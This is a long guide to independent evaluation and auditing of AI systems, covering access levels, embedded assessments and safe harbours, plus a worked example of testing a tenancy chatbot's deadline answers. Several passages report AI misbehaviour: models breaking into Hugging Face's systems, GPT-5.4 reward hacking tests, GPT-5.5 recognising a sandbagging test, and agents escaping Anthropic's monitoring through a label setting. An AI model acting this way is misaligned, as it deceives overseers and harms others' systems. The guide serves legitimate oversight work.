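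Access to a model's internals lets an evaluator measure things she would otherwise have to estimate. Suppose a model is about to state a notice period and gives "28 days" a 2% probability and the correct "14 days" the rest. An evaluator who can see these probabilities finds the error in one run. If she could see only the answers, she could ask 100 times and still have a 13% chance of missing it. With deeper access, she can also study the model's internal activity as it runs, or retrain it on examples of a task to check for abilities that ordinary questions miss. Access to the model does not, however, show her how the developer's staff use it.

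Documents and interviews can give an evaluator information that a developer's public report leaves out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of a risk report by Anthropic. For that review, METR had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Interviews can also bring out concerns that nobody has written down, although employees may censor themselves in front of an outsider.

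Written policies can still differ from what the software does. When METR tested Anthropic's live monitoring in March 2026, it found that the system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Someone could change that label with one setting, and the agent would then escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know the infrastructure. It also found that the system missed agents started by other agents. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours, which shows how quickly a finding about a live system can become outdated.

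### Access Levels for the EU Code of Practice

The EU's code for general-purpose models calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define the term. It allows for three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" methods. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues propose an Access Level for each standard. The levels are their interpretation of the code and have no legal force.

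| | AL1: best practice | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers before release; reasoning traces; versions from different points in training; helpful-only versions; filters on or off | Retraining on the evaluator's data; output probabilities; the filters' responses | Full view of the model's internal activity; control over how retraining works; direct access to the filters |
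| Information | The model's instructions and tools; topics in the training data; how the safeguards work and perform | Tool configurations and settings; detailed methods of internal tests | Make-up of the training data; full internal test reports; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Releases that depend on the evaluation |

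The code gives a figure of twenty business days for most evaluations. In 2025, the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, which is enough to run existing tests but hardly enough to design new ones or repeat those that go wrong. An evaluator with so little time would also struggle to use the extra material in AL2 and AL3, except for output probabilities, which reduce the number of runs she needs.

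Extra documents do not make up for shallow access to the model. An evaluator could read the entire training dataset and still miss a backdoor that examining the model's internals might reveal.

In January the researchers considered AL2 clearly within reach of the leading developers, but they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried to assess a closed model with the full view AL3 provides. That may be starting to change. OpenAI has agreed to let Goodfire analyse the internals of its models, though mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

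### How far the auditors must trust the company

The Access Levels describe what someone testing a model receives. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* describe how much confidence an audit deserves, and the higher ones cover the whole company. Auditors at the lower levels have to trust the company more.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | Assumption about the company's honesty | Feasible from (January 2026 estimate) |
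|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests through an interface; some internal documents | Its statements are largely true | Already feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to internals; company records; interviews across departments | It is not actively deceiving the auditors, and the parts they sample are typical | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models; any system or decision; continuous monitoring | It may cut corners or hide things, but has not compromised the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
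| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Checks on hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | None: the audit should work even if the company tries hard to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

Suppose a developer states that it has trained no models beyond those on its list. At AAL-1, the auditors would record the statement but could do little to check it. At AAL-2, they would compare it with the developer's records of computing use, but could miss a training run missing from them. At AAL-3, they would account for the computing power continuously, so a large hidden run would leave a gap unless someone had tampered with the monitoring. At AAL-4, they would also inspect the hardware for tampering.

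*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The dates in the table assume large investments that might not happen. Its very rough cost estimates rise from $1 million or more for AAL-2 to several million a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

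A company can also weaken an audit by refusing to give the auditors what they ask for. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that if the company has no adequate reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. A claim that the auditors could not check should not pass just because they found nothing wrong with it.

### Embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late for some risks. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during internal testing, before the stage at which outsiders usually test models.

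In their September paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions for the developer and the evaluator to settle before they start.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of the developer's own AI agents; limits on what those agents can do; whether models behave as intended | At least all three |
| How to gather information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of an employee doing similar work |
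| How long to stay | A fixed period; until the work is finished; continuously | Continuously |
| When to investigate | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after particular events; unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms to agree | Access; security; independence; legal protection | All four, in advance |
| What to publish | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
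| Where to take serious concerns | No set route; a senior safety employee; the board; a government body | The senior employee, then the board, and eventually government as a last resort |

The most demanding recommendation is that evaluators get any relevant information they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. Most contracts instead list what the evaluator may see. A list is easier for the developer's security team to manage, but the people writing it cannot know what information the evaluator will turn out to need.

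The case for a continuous presence is that developers keep changing their models, monitoring and permissions. US regulators station at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant for similar reasons. Inspectors who share an office with the people they inspect may become reluctant to criticise them, so Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review the findings. They accept regular visits without a fixed end date as a temporary substitute where there are too few evaluators for a continuous presence.

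The early assessments were much smaller. The first was METR's March visit to Anthropic, which one person carried out over three weeks. In July and August, a small team from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, instead of the planned two, investigating the Hugging Face incident. The team could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and the transcripts it received were missing about 10% of the agents' activity. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses.

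### Whether the companies have kept their promises

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team and giving it "ongoing access", with desks, laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk assessors. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no specific commitments for their companies.

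Anthropic has started to do what Amodei promised. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its results. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. The announcement cannot show whether METR will get material that Anthropic would rather withhold, so METR's reports will be better evidence.

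OpenAI has kept only part of its promise. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six staying for four months. If all six work full time, that would be over thirty times the working time of METR's March visit.

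OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but reached the same conclusion. Apollo and Transluce also work for a fixed period, whereas Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence.

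One of Apollo's terms limits the value of talking to OpenAI's staff. Apollo cannot publish what an employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that her team often skipped a safety check, and no record of this existed, OpenAI could keep the remark out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could still use the remark to decide what to investigate, and could tell readers that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

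Neither company's arrangement amounts to AAL-3, under which auditors could examine any system or decision and someone other than the developer would pay them.

### Protecting secrets on both sides

Developers have good reasons to be careful about access, since an attacker who stole an evaluator's password might be able to remove safety controls or copy the model's weights. Working on site reduces this danger because the evaluator can use a company laptop in a locked room without connecting over the internet. The developer can also limit her permissions, log what she opens and set her account to expire. If she works off site, an interface can let her study parts of the model's internal activity while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

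Intellectual property is harder to protect on site, since an evaluator may overhear a conversation or notice how engineers solve a problem, and she keeps that knowledge when she leaves. Developers can seat evaluators away from unrelated work, check any material they take out and make them wait before joining a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator under such a rule may pose less risk than an employee who can move straight to a rival.

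Lawyers worry that an evaluator's findings could end up in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a US federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. A developer that volunteers for an assessment could therefore create evidence against itself, while a competitor that refuses would not. The contract can require the evaluator to warn the developer about any legal demand, if the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. Charnock and colleagues accept that this removes only part of the risk, because an assessment that could never uncover anything embarrassing would be worthless. The disadvantage to volunteers is also an argument for making assessments compulsory.

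Evaluators also need to keep some information from the developer. If a developer sees the test questions, it can train the model on them or adjust its filters to block them, and the next result will be misleadingly good. A developer's laptop that protects its files may also let it see what the evaluator is testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends secure environments in which the developer can neither watch nor influence the tests.

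One method uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that can run a program without showing its contents to the computer's owner. The developer puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the questions, and neither can see what the other supplied. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but as of January 2026 it had done so only on small systems not in commercial use. Until enclaves can handle the largest models, evaluators can hold back some of their questions and write new ones for each visit.

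### Safe harbours for uninvited researchers

A researcher without a contract has none of these protections. To check whether a model refuses to help with fraud, she has to ask it for help with fraud, which looks the same to the developer's filters as a real attempt. The developer might close her account before she finishes.

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people for testing a service in good faith and within published rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds for AI in 2024. A legal safe harbour protects researchers from being sued, and a technical one protects them from losing their accounts. Researchers may need both, since a promise not to sue is little help to someone who can no longer use the model. Security researchers already have something similar. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their published policies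 as authorised and promise not to take legal action over it.

Rules that protect researchers need limits, or a thief could claim to be a researcher after being caught. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns against creating a gap in which nobody is liable for harm. A company's promise not to take legal action binds only that company. A prosecutor could still bring charges, and another company could still sue if the researcher reached its systems by accident. A law could offer wider protection.

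The charity could publish a one-page policy for people like the law student who finds wrong eviction dates. The policy might allow anyone to ask the chatbot up to 500 questions about invented tenants, forbid attempts to read other people's conversations, and give an address for reporting faults. The charity should also ask researchers to begin any message about an imaginary court hearing with the word "test". Otherwise the filter would pass the message to an adviser, who might keep real tenants waiting for half an hour while working on an invented case.

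The charity cannot promise that the developer won't act against the student. Her questions reach the developer through the charity's account, so several suspicious questions might lead the developer to suspend the chatbot for everybody. The charity should get the developer's written agreement before it publishes the policy.

### What the charity can open to its evaluators

The charity can let an evaluator inspect everything it added to the service, but not the model's internals, which it has never had access to itself. The January paper's most detailed category of information about how a service is set up includes the software that assembles the model's prompts and the checks on outside sources of knowledge. The charity has all of this, along with the filter, the logs, the change records and the staff who maintain them.

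A test copy of the chatbot would let the engineer change one part at a time. She could turn off the filter, lift the 80-word limit on answers or replace a guidance page and see what changes. She could also send questions straight to the model through the charity's account, without the instructions or pages. If the model alone gave tenants' time limit for challenging a notice as 28 days, while the chatbot gave the correct 14, she would know the right answer depended on the search working. The charity could then set the chatbot not to give a deadline whenever the search returns nothing.

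She could not turn off the developer's own filters or read any instructions it had added, so "the model alone" would still include those. Nor could she show why the model had learned the old period, or whether the next version will have learned the new one. The charity could ask the developer four things on her behalf:

- whether the interface can return reasoning traces or output probabilities
- whether the developer will keep the model version fixed during the tests
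- whether it will leave the charity's account open if the tests look like misuse
- whether it will answer the engineer's written questions.

A large developer may ignore a customer this small, but it might listen to a funder asking on behalf of twenty charities. If the charity had used a model with downloadable weights, the engineer could have examined its internals without asking anyone, though two days would be too short to learn much from them.

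The tenants' privacy also limits what the evaluators should see. The solicitor needs to read 200 conversations, while the engineer can do most of her work with log entries that leave out the text. The solicitor should choose her sample from the full list of entry numbers before staff remove the names. If staff prepared a set of anonymous conversations first, they could leave out the bad ones. The solicitor can read the sample on a charity laptop in the office and keep her own notes, as long as they don't identify any tenant.

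The evaluators' test questions will also end up in the charity's log, and perhaps in the developer's copy. Staff could then correct only the pages behind those questions, so the solicitor should hold back perhaps 50 questions for a return visit.

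## Running the tests and recording them so that others can check

The solicitor and the engineer now have a test copy of the chatbot and access to its logs. They should make most of their decisions about the test before asking the first question, and record those decisions and all the chatbot's answers. Otherwise, nobody else could repeat their work or tell whether they had counted the mistakes fairly.

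Two official documents set out a procedure that evaluators can use. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2, January 2026) covers benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) that software runs and marks. *Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft with more advice for outside evaluators. The network joins government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU. Its guidance leaves out tests of agents, deliberate attacks on safeguards and studies of how AI changes what people can do. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to pay particular attention to agents next.

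### Stating the claim

Evaluators first write down the claim they want to test, because the claim determines how they should set up the chatbot. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim. If the claim is about what a model can do at its best, evaluators should give it the strongest tools and software a capable user would have. If the claim is that one model beats another, they should test both with the same tasks, scoring and budget. If the claim is that safeguards will hold, they should mount the strongest attack a realistic opponent could.

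The charity's claim is about ordinary use, so the test copy should have the same instructions, guidance pages, filter and settings as the live chatbot. The solicitor writes, "In October 2026, the chatbot gives a wrong date in answer to some percentage of tenants' questions about the deadline for challenging a notice." Before any testing, she asks the director what percentage would make the charity stop giving dates, and the director says 3%.

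Next, the solicitor defines a wrong date as any date other than the last day on which the tenant could act, and records late and early dates separately, as the technical file does. An answer that gives no date and refers the tenant to an adviser goes in a third category. The network recommends measuring the parts of a skill separately where possible. The chatbot has to find the right notice period and add the days correctly, and the engineer can measure these separately because the test log shows what the date calculator received.

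These definitions affect the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what the evaluators say it measures. If the solicitor reported that the chatbot "gives good advice" because its dates were right, the test would not support that claim, since an answer can give the right date and omit the form the tenant must send. The test also would not show whether tenants act in time, which would take a study of people using the chatbot. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about such studies.

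### Choosing the questions

Evaluators usually begin by looking for an existing benchmark. The network advises them to read some of its questions, check that it is neither too easy nor too hard, and consider whether the model may have seen the answers in training. Public benchmarks are unlikely to cover notices in this county, and a high score on a general law exam would be weak evidence that the model handles them well. The evaluators therefore have to write their own questions, and the network's guidance does not cover how to do that. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's aims.

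Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST considers automated benchmarks most useful when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time. Eviction deadlines meet the first two conditions but not the third, because the law on notice periods changed on 26 May. The answer key must therefore state the date on which its answers were correct.

The solicitor adapts 500 real questions from the log. She changes the dates and anything that could identify a tenant, but leaves the spelling mistakes and missing details. If she wrote neat questions of her own, such as "My notice is dated 1 June", the chatbot might do better than it does with a tenant who types "got letter tues says i have to go". One in ten of the logged deadline questions is in Polish, so she keeps that proportion.

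The engineer also checks that the chatbot cannot find the answers to the test questions. Staff have their own set of 100 deadline questions, and if someone had saved the answer key in the guidance library, the search tool might return it. That would be a small case of contamination, in which a model scores well because it has already seen the answers or can look them up. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a voluntary programme, begun in summer 2026, that tests models on data they have not seen.

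### Fixing the protocol and keeping the final questions apart

A protocol sets out which questions the evaluators will ask, how many times, with which settings, and how they will mark the answers. The solicitor and the engineer send a one-page version to the funder before testing starts. Researchers call this preregistration, and it stops evaluators from adjusting the rules once they can see which rule gives the more convenient result.

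Missing answers show why this is useful. In the main run, the chatbot gives 345 right dates, 24 wrong dates and 31 answers with no date. The error rate is 6% if the evaluators divide by all 400 questions, but 6.5% if they divide by the 369 answers that contain a date. Both are defensible. The protocol specifies all 400, because the claim is about questions.

Evaluators almost always need to try things out first, but the network says that using the final-score questions for this is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result. These percentages suit an evaluator who must adjust prompts many times to find a model's best performance. The charity's evaluators only need to get their script and marking rules to work, so they divide the 500 questions differently.

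| Set | Questions | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring | 5 | Reading answers closely to see what the chatbot does |
| Tuning | 45 | Correcting the test script and the marking rules |
| Final | 400 | The reported result |
| Held back | 50 | A return visit |

If they had kept only 100 questions for the final set and found the same 6% error rate, the range of plausible rates would have been about 3% to 12%. The network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and accepts that the number of questions often matters more.

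The charity's own 100 questions are no longer a fair test. Staff rerun them after each change and correct whatever fails, so the chatbot has in effect been fitted to them. It got 2% of them wrong in July, while the evaluators found an error rate of 6%. Chance could explain the gap, but part of it may come from this repeated fitting.

### Running the test and keeping the record

The network advises evaluators to start with small runs so that they can find faults in the script before spending money on the full set. It also recommends standard software such as Inspect or Moonshot, because evaluators who write everything themselves are more likely to introduce errors. The logs are similar to those of the live service but also include the marks. The table shows which records the charity's evaluators keep.

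| Item | Entry in the test record | Why somebody checking would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | One page, sent to the funder on 9 October 2026 | To see that nobody changed the rules afterwards |
| Model and provider | The developer's exact version identifier; the developer's own computers | The same model can perform differently on another company's computers |
| Settings | Randomness, reasoning effort and length limit, all as in the live chatbot | Higher effort usually improves answers and costs more |
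| Harness and safeguards | Instructions version 14; search index of 8 October; date calculator; filter on | The score belongs to the whole set-up |
| Budget | Three runs, one attempt per question in each; about £15 | To judge whether more effort might change the result |
| Code version | Test script 1.2, with a saved copy | To repeat the test exactly |
| Questions and key | Four sets, correct on 12 October | To find errors in the key |
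| All runs | Two small trials; one run that stopped after 130 questions when the developer's service failed; three full runs | To see that the evaluators did not pick the best run |
| Full logs | Every question, page retrieved, tool call, answer and mark | To re-mark the answers |
| Marking checks | Which answers the solicitor read, and each mark she changed | To judge how far to trust the program |

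Testers can easily overlook the provider and the settings, though both can affect a model's answers. A hosting company may store the model's weights at lower precision to save money, or limit how much text the model can read. Setting the randomness to zero does not make answers fully repeatable, because they can still vary with how the company groups requests for processing.

Testers need to record the runs they discard, because otherwise they could report only a flattering result. If the chatbot's true error rate is 6% and someone tests it five times, with a different 100 questions each time, there is about a one in four chance that at least one test will show two errors or fewer. A report of that test alone could mislead readers even if it described every step accurately.

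The network admits it does not know which of these practices a small team should put first. A sensible rule for the charity is to save whatever it cannot recreate. The solicitor can calculate a range or re-mark a saved answer next year, but she cannot recover an answer she did not save or a model version the developer has withdrawn.

### Checking the marks and reading the transcripts

Marking 400 answers by hand would take the solicitor 33 hours at five minutes each, so a program compares each date with the answer key. Many tests have no such simple check, so evaluators use a second language model to judge the answers against written criteria. The network recommends comparing the model's marks with a person's on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can tempt evaluators to test whatever software can mark. The charity's program, for example, can check a date but not whether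 the chatbot explained an important exception.

The program marks 29 of the first 400 answers as wrong. The solicitor reads all 29 and changes five of the marks, which leaves 24 wrong answers. Two of the five gave the right date in words that the program did not recognise, and the other three were marked wrong because of mistakes in her own answer key.

Reading only the failures could bias the result, because correcting them can only lower the error rate. The solicitor therefore also reads a random 60 of the 340 answers that the program passed, and finds nothing wrong. Up to about 15 of the 340 could still be wrong without any appearing in her sample. She thinks that unlikely, since comparing two dates is a simple task, and she records how many she read so that others can disagree.

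The transcripts, the full records of each exchange, also help explain the errors. Nine of the 24 wrong answers drew on the same guidance page, about notices from housing associations, so correcting that page might remove more than a third of the errors. The shared source also makes the errors less independent than assumed in a simple calculation.

### How much 24 errors in 400 can show

A different set of 400 questions would probably not have produced exactly 24 errors. Evaluators express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For a proportion, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

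(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of wrong answers (0.06), *n* is the number of questions (400), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is (0.0648 ± 0.0238) / 1.0096, or about 4.1% to 8.8%. All of it lies above the director's limit of 3%, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation for the bad result.

The table uses the charity's estimate of about 2,000 deadline questions a month, since most tenants ask about other things. If each of the chatbot's 40,000 monthly conversations included one question like those tested, between about 1,600 and 3,500 of them would contain a wrong date.

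| Result | Share | 95% interval | Wrong dates a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors: 24 of 400 | 6% | 4.1% to 8.8% | 81 to 175 |
| Late dates only: 17 of 400 | 4.3% | 2.7% to 6.7% | 53 to 134 |
| Questions in Polish: 6 of 40 | 15% | 7% to 29% | 14 to 58, from 200 questions |
| If there had been no errors: 0 of 400 | 0% | Up to 0.75% | Up to 15 |

The Polish result is worrying, but it is imprecise because it rests on only 40 questions. A funder who wanted a firm answer about Polish speakers would have to pay for more questions.

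The last row shows that the chatbot could have answered all 400 questions correctly and still had a true error rate above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of 400 right answers in a row is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.75%. Dividing three by the number of questions gives about the same error rate. To support a claim that less than 1% of answers are wrong, the evaluators would need about 300 questions with no errors, and for 0.1% they would need about 3,000.

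By the same calculation, the corrected chatbot could get all 50 held-back questions right on the return visit and still have a true error rate of nearly 6%. The solicitor will need to write more questions if the charity wants to show that its repairs worked.

Repeating questions does not solve this problem. The evaluators ran the 400 questions three times and found 24, 22 and 27 errors, which shows how much the answers vary by chance. But treating the three runs as a test of 1,200 different questions would give an interval of 4.9% to 7.6%, which is too narrow, because a chatbot that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. In AI 800-3, a document on the statistics of benchmarks, NIST uses generalised linear mixed models, which can account for differences in difficulty between questions. It illustrates them with data from 22 language models on three benchmarks.

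An evaluator could also report different failure rates from the same three runs. Counting the 33 questions that the chatbot got wrong at least once gives 8%, while counting only the 16 it got wrong every time gives 4%. The second method, which researchers call pass@3, counts a question as passed if any of the three answers was right. It suits a programmer who can test three attempts and keep the one that works, but a tenant cannot tell which of three dates is correct. Because a tenant normally asks once, the average failure rate across the runs, about 6%, is the fairest summary.

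Checking whether intervals overlap is a crude way to compare two versions of a service that answer the same questions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation ministry, uses this check to compare a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with an interval of 74% to 89%, with another that gets 87. Because the intervals overlap, it says, there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better. But suppose a new version of the chatbot makes 14 errors on the 400 questions instead of 24. The intervals overlap, yet if the new version corrected 12 old errors and made only two new ones, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

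These intervals don't account for errors in the answer key, unrepresentative questions or later updates to the model. As one check, the solicitor compares the test's error rate with that of the 200 logged answers she read separately. Of those, 11 (5.5%) were wrong, which is close enough to the test's rate to suggest that her questions resemble the ones tenants ask.

### Cheating, budgets and models that notice the test

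Errors in interpreting results can be far larger than sampling error. OpenAI describes three evaluations by other organisations in which the first score would have misled readers.

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which METR estimates the model would succeed at a given rate. At first, GPT-5.4 appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Counting only the successes achieved without reward hacking reduced the estimate to about 6 hours.

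The lower figure is the better guide to useful work, since an employer gains nothing from a program that only tricks its own tests. But the cheating also matters, because a model that takes shortcuts in a test may take them in use. OpenAI recommends reporting which successes the evaluators disqualified and why. A reader given only the final figure could not see how much it depended on the reviewers' judgement.

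In the second example, the UK AI Security Institute tested models' ability to attack simulated computer networks. When it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at the highest budget, so the result was a minimum estimate of what the models could do. A report that gave only the score at 10 million tokens could have led a government to underestimate the danger.

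But too much elicitation can distort the results. The network warns that evaluators can overfit, tuning their prompts so closely to particular tasks that the score no longer reflects general ability. OpenAI adds that a safeguard test with an unrealistically large budget can overstate a risk, and suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attack works once in 50 attempts and each attempt costs £2, a success costs about £100, which many criminals could afford.

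The harness, meaning the software around the model, can affect results as much as the budget. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness condensed earlier material so that the model did not lose track. OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models through Codex, its own coding tool, as a minimum. It has an interest in how its models score, but people do use the models this way, and a bare interface could hide abilities that matter for safety. A harness that suits one company's model may disadvantage other companies' models in a comparison. METR uses a small set of common harnesses for its time-horizon estimates, and it retested models when it changed its infrastructure.

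The third example, from Apollo Research, concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to sandbag, or underperform on purpose, by including information suggesting that high scores might lead the developer to remove the model's abilities or block its release. The model still scored 99.6% to 100%. But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with 0% of samples without the reason to underperform.

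The scores alone cannot show whether the model answered honestly because it does not sandbag or because it noticed that it was being checked for sandbagging. The 52% does not show that the model changed its behaviour, and the true share could be higher because, as the network points out, a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Evaluators who see signs that a model recognised a test should report them beside the score.

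The charity asks outside researchers to put the word "test" in messages about imaginary court hearings, which might make the model more careful. The evaluators leave the word out because their test copy of the chatbot does not pass messages to real advisers. The error rate was similar in the logged conversations, where no tenant was running a test, which is further evidence that the chatbot did not behave much better for the evaluators.

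### The STREAM checklist

Evaluators who keep all these records still have to decide which to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its checklist has six headings, and most of it would suit tests on other subjects. The right-hand column applies the checklist to the charity.

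| Heading | Examples of what a report should state | The evaluators' entry |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which results would confirm or rule out the concern; a sample question | Above 3%, the chatbot should stop giving dates |
| Test construction and marking | Number of questions; how the evaluators checked the marking | 400 questions; the solicitor read all failures and 60 passes |
| Elicitation | Exact model version; active safeguards | Version identifier; filter on |
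| Performance | Uncertainty; number of runs; results under other conditions | 6%, with an interval of 4.1% to 8.8%; three runs |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test | Two advisers got 3 of 100 wrong |
| Interpretation | What would disprove the conclusion; disagreements; time allowed before release | The engineer thinks one bad page explains much of the result |

The baseline is the most useful addition for the charity. Without it, the director might assume that sending every deadline question to an adviser would eliminate errors. The advisers' error rate of 3% has an interval of about 1% to 8.5%, so the test does not establish that they are more accurate than the chatbot.

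STREAM and the network's guidance both cover model versions, elicitation, marking and uncertainty. STREAM puts more weight on how a result led to a decision and also asks for predictions of near-term performance. Its checklist has no items for the code version, the hosting company or discarded runs, which matter more to someone repeating the test than to someone reading about it. The charity's evaluators could use the network's guidance for their files and STREAM for their report.

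McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM assesses the reporting, not the test. A report could satisfy every item and still describe a test with badly chosen questions, though a reader would have a good chance of noticing. If publishing a detail could help an attacker, they suggest giving it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including that body's statement in the report. The solicitor has a milder version of this problem, because a future model may be trained on her 400 questions if she publishes them. She could publish ten and let another evaluator see the rest in confidence.

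### What published results leave out

Few published test results come with records like these. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (June 2026) measured how much is missing. They reviewed 52 papers on good evaluation practice, interviewed people who produce or use test results, and listed what a report should contain. They then built a system that gathers results from leaderboards, testing software and contributors, matches different names for the same model or benchmark, and checks which details are present. It covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

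The main finding is that 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method in the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. The requirement was low, since for most tests it consisted of two settings, the temperature (the degree of randomness) and the maximum length of the answer. Temperature was missing from 93.9% of the combinations and maximum length from 95.6%. Records of agent tests should also have included a plan and limits for the run, but none did.

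Independent checking was rare as well. Of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. Where more than one party had reported, scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 7.2% of pairs. The share was 52% among the 181 groups in which different organisations had reported on the same measure. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the threshold does not adjust for the number of questions in each test.

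Reuel and colleagues compared developers with third parties directly on 180 pairs that both had reported. On average, developers had supplied 0.0% of the basic details another evaluator would need, and third parties had supplied 16.6%. Independent evaluation therefore does not guarantee a usable record, so a funder should ask for one in the contract.

These figures describe what reached a public database, and evaluators may hold more in their own files. Details may also have been lost when the system collected scores from leaderboards. Some models do not let customers set the temperature, so an empty temperature field is not always an omission. The collection also overrepresents English-language benchmarks and very large models. Even so, a reader who finds one of these scores usually cannot repeat the test without contacting whoever ran it.

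The gaps vary by subject. For 15.1% of agent benchmark results, the developer was the only party reporting, compared with 0.8% of safety benchmark results. The harness and the budget can also change scores most on agent tests, so a second evaluator with a full record would be most useful there.

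## Reporting the findings and acting on them

The solicitor and the engineer have a test record detailed enough for someone else to repeat their work. The trustees need a shorter document covering what the evaluators found, how much to trust the findings and what to do next. It also has to reach people who can demand an answer from the charity, because if only the director reads it, the director can choose to change nothing.

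### What a report should state

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a standard structure covering an audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Charnock and colleagues would add the main uncertainties and any recommendations the company has not yet addressed. The table gives invented extracts from the report on the tenancy chatbot.

| Item | Entry in the report | Mistake it helps to prevent |
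|---|---|---|
| Scope | "We tested questions about the deadline for challenging a notice. We did not test advice on repairs, rent or deposits." | Treating the result as a verdict on the whole chatbot |
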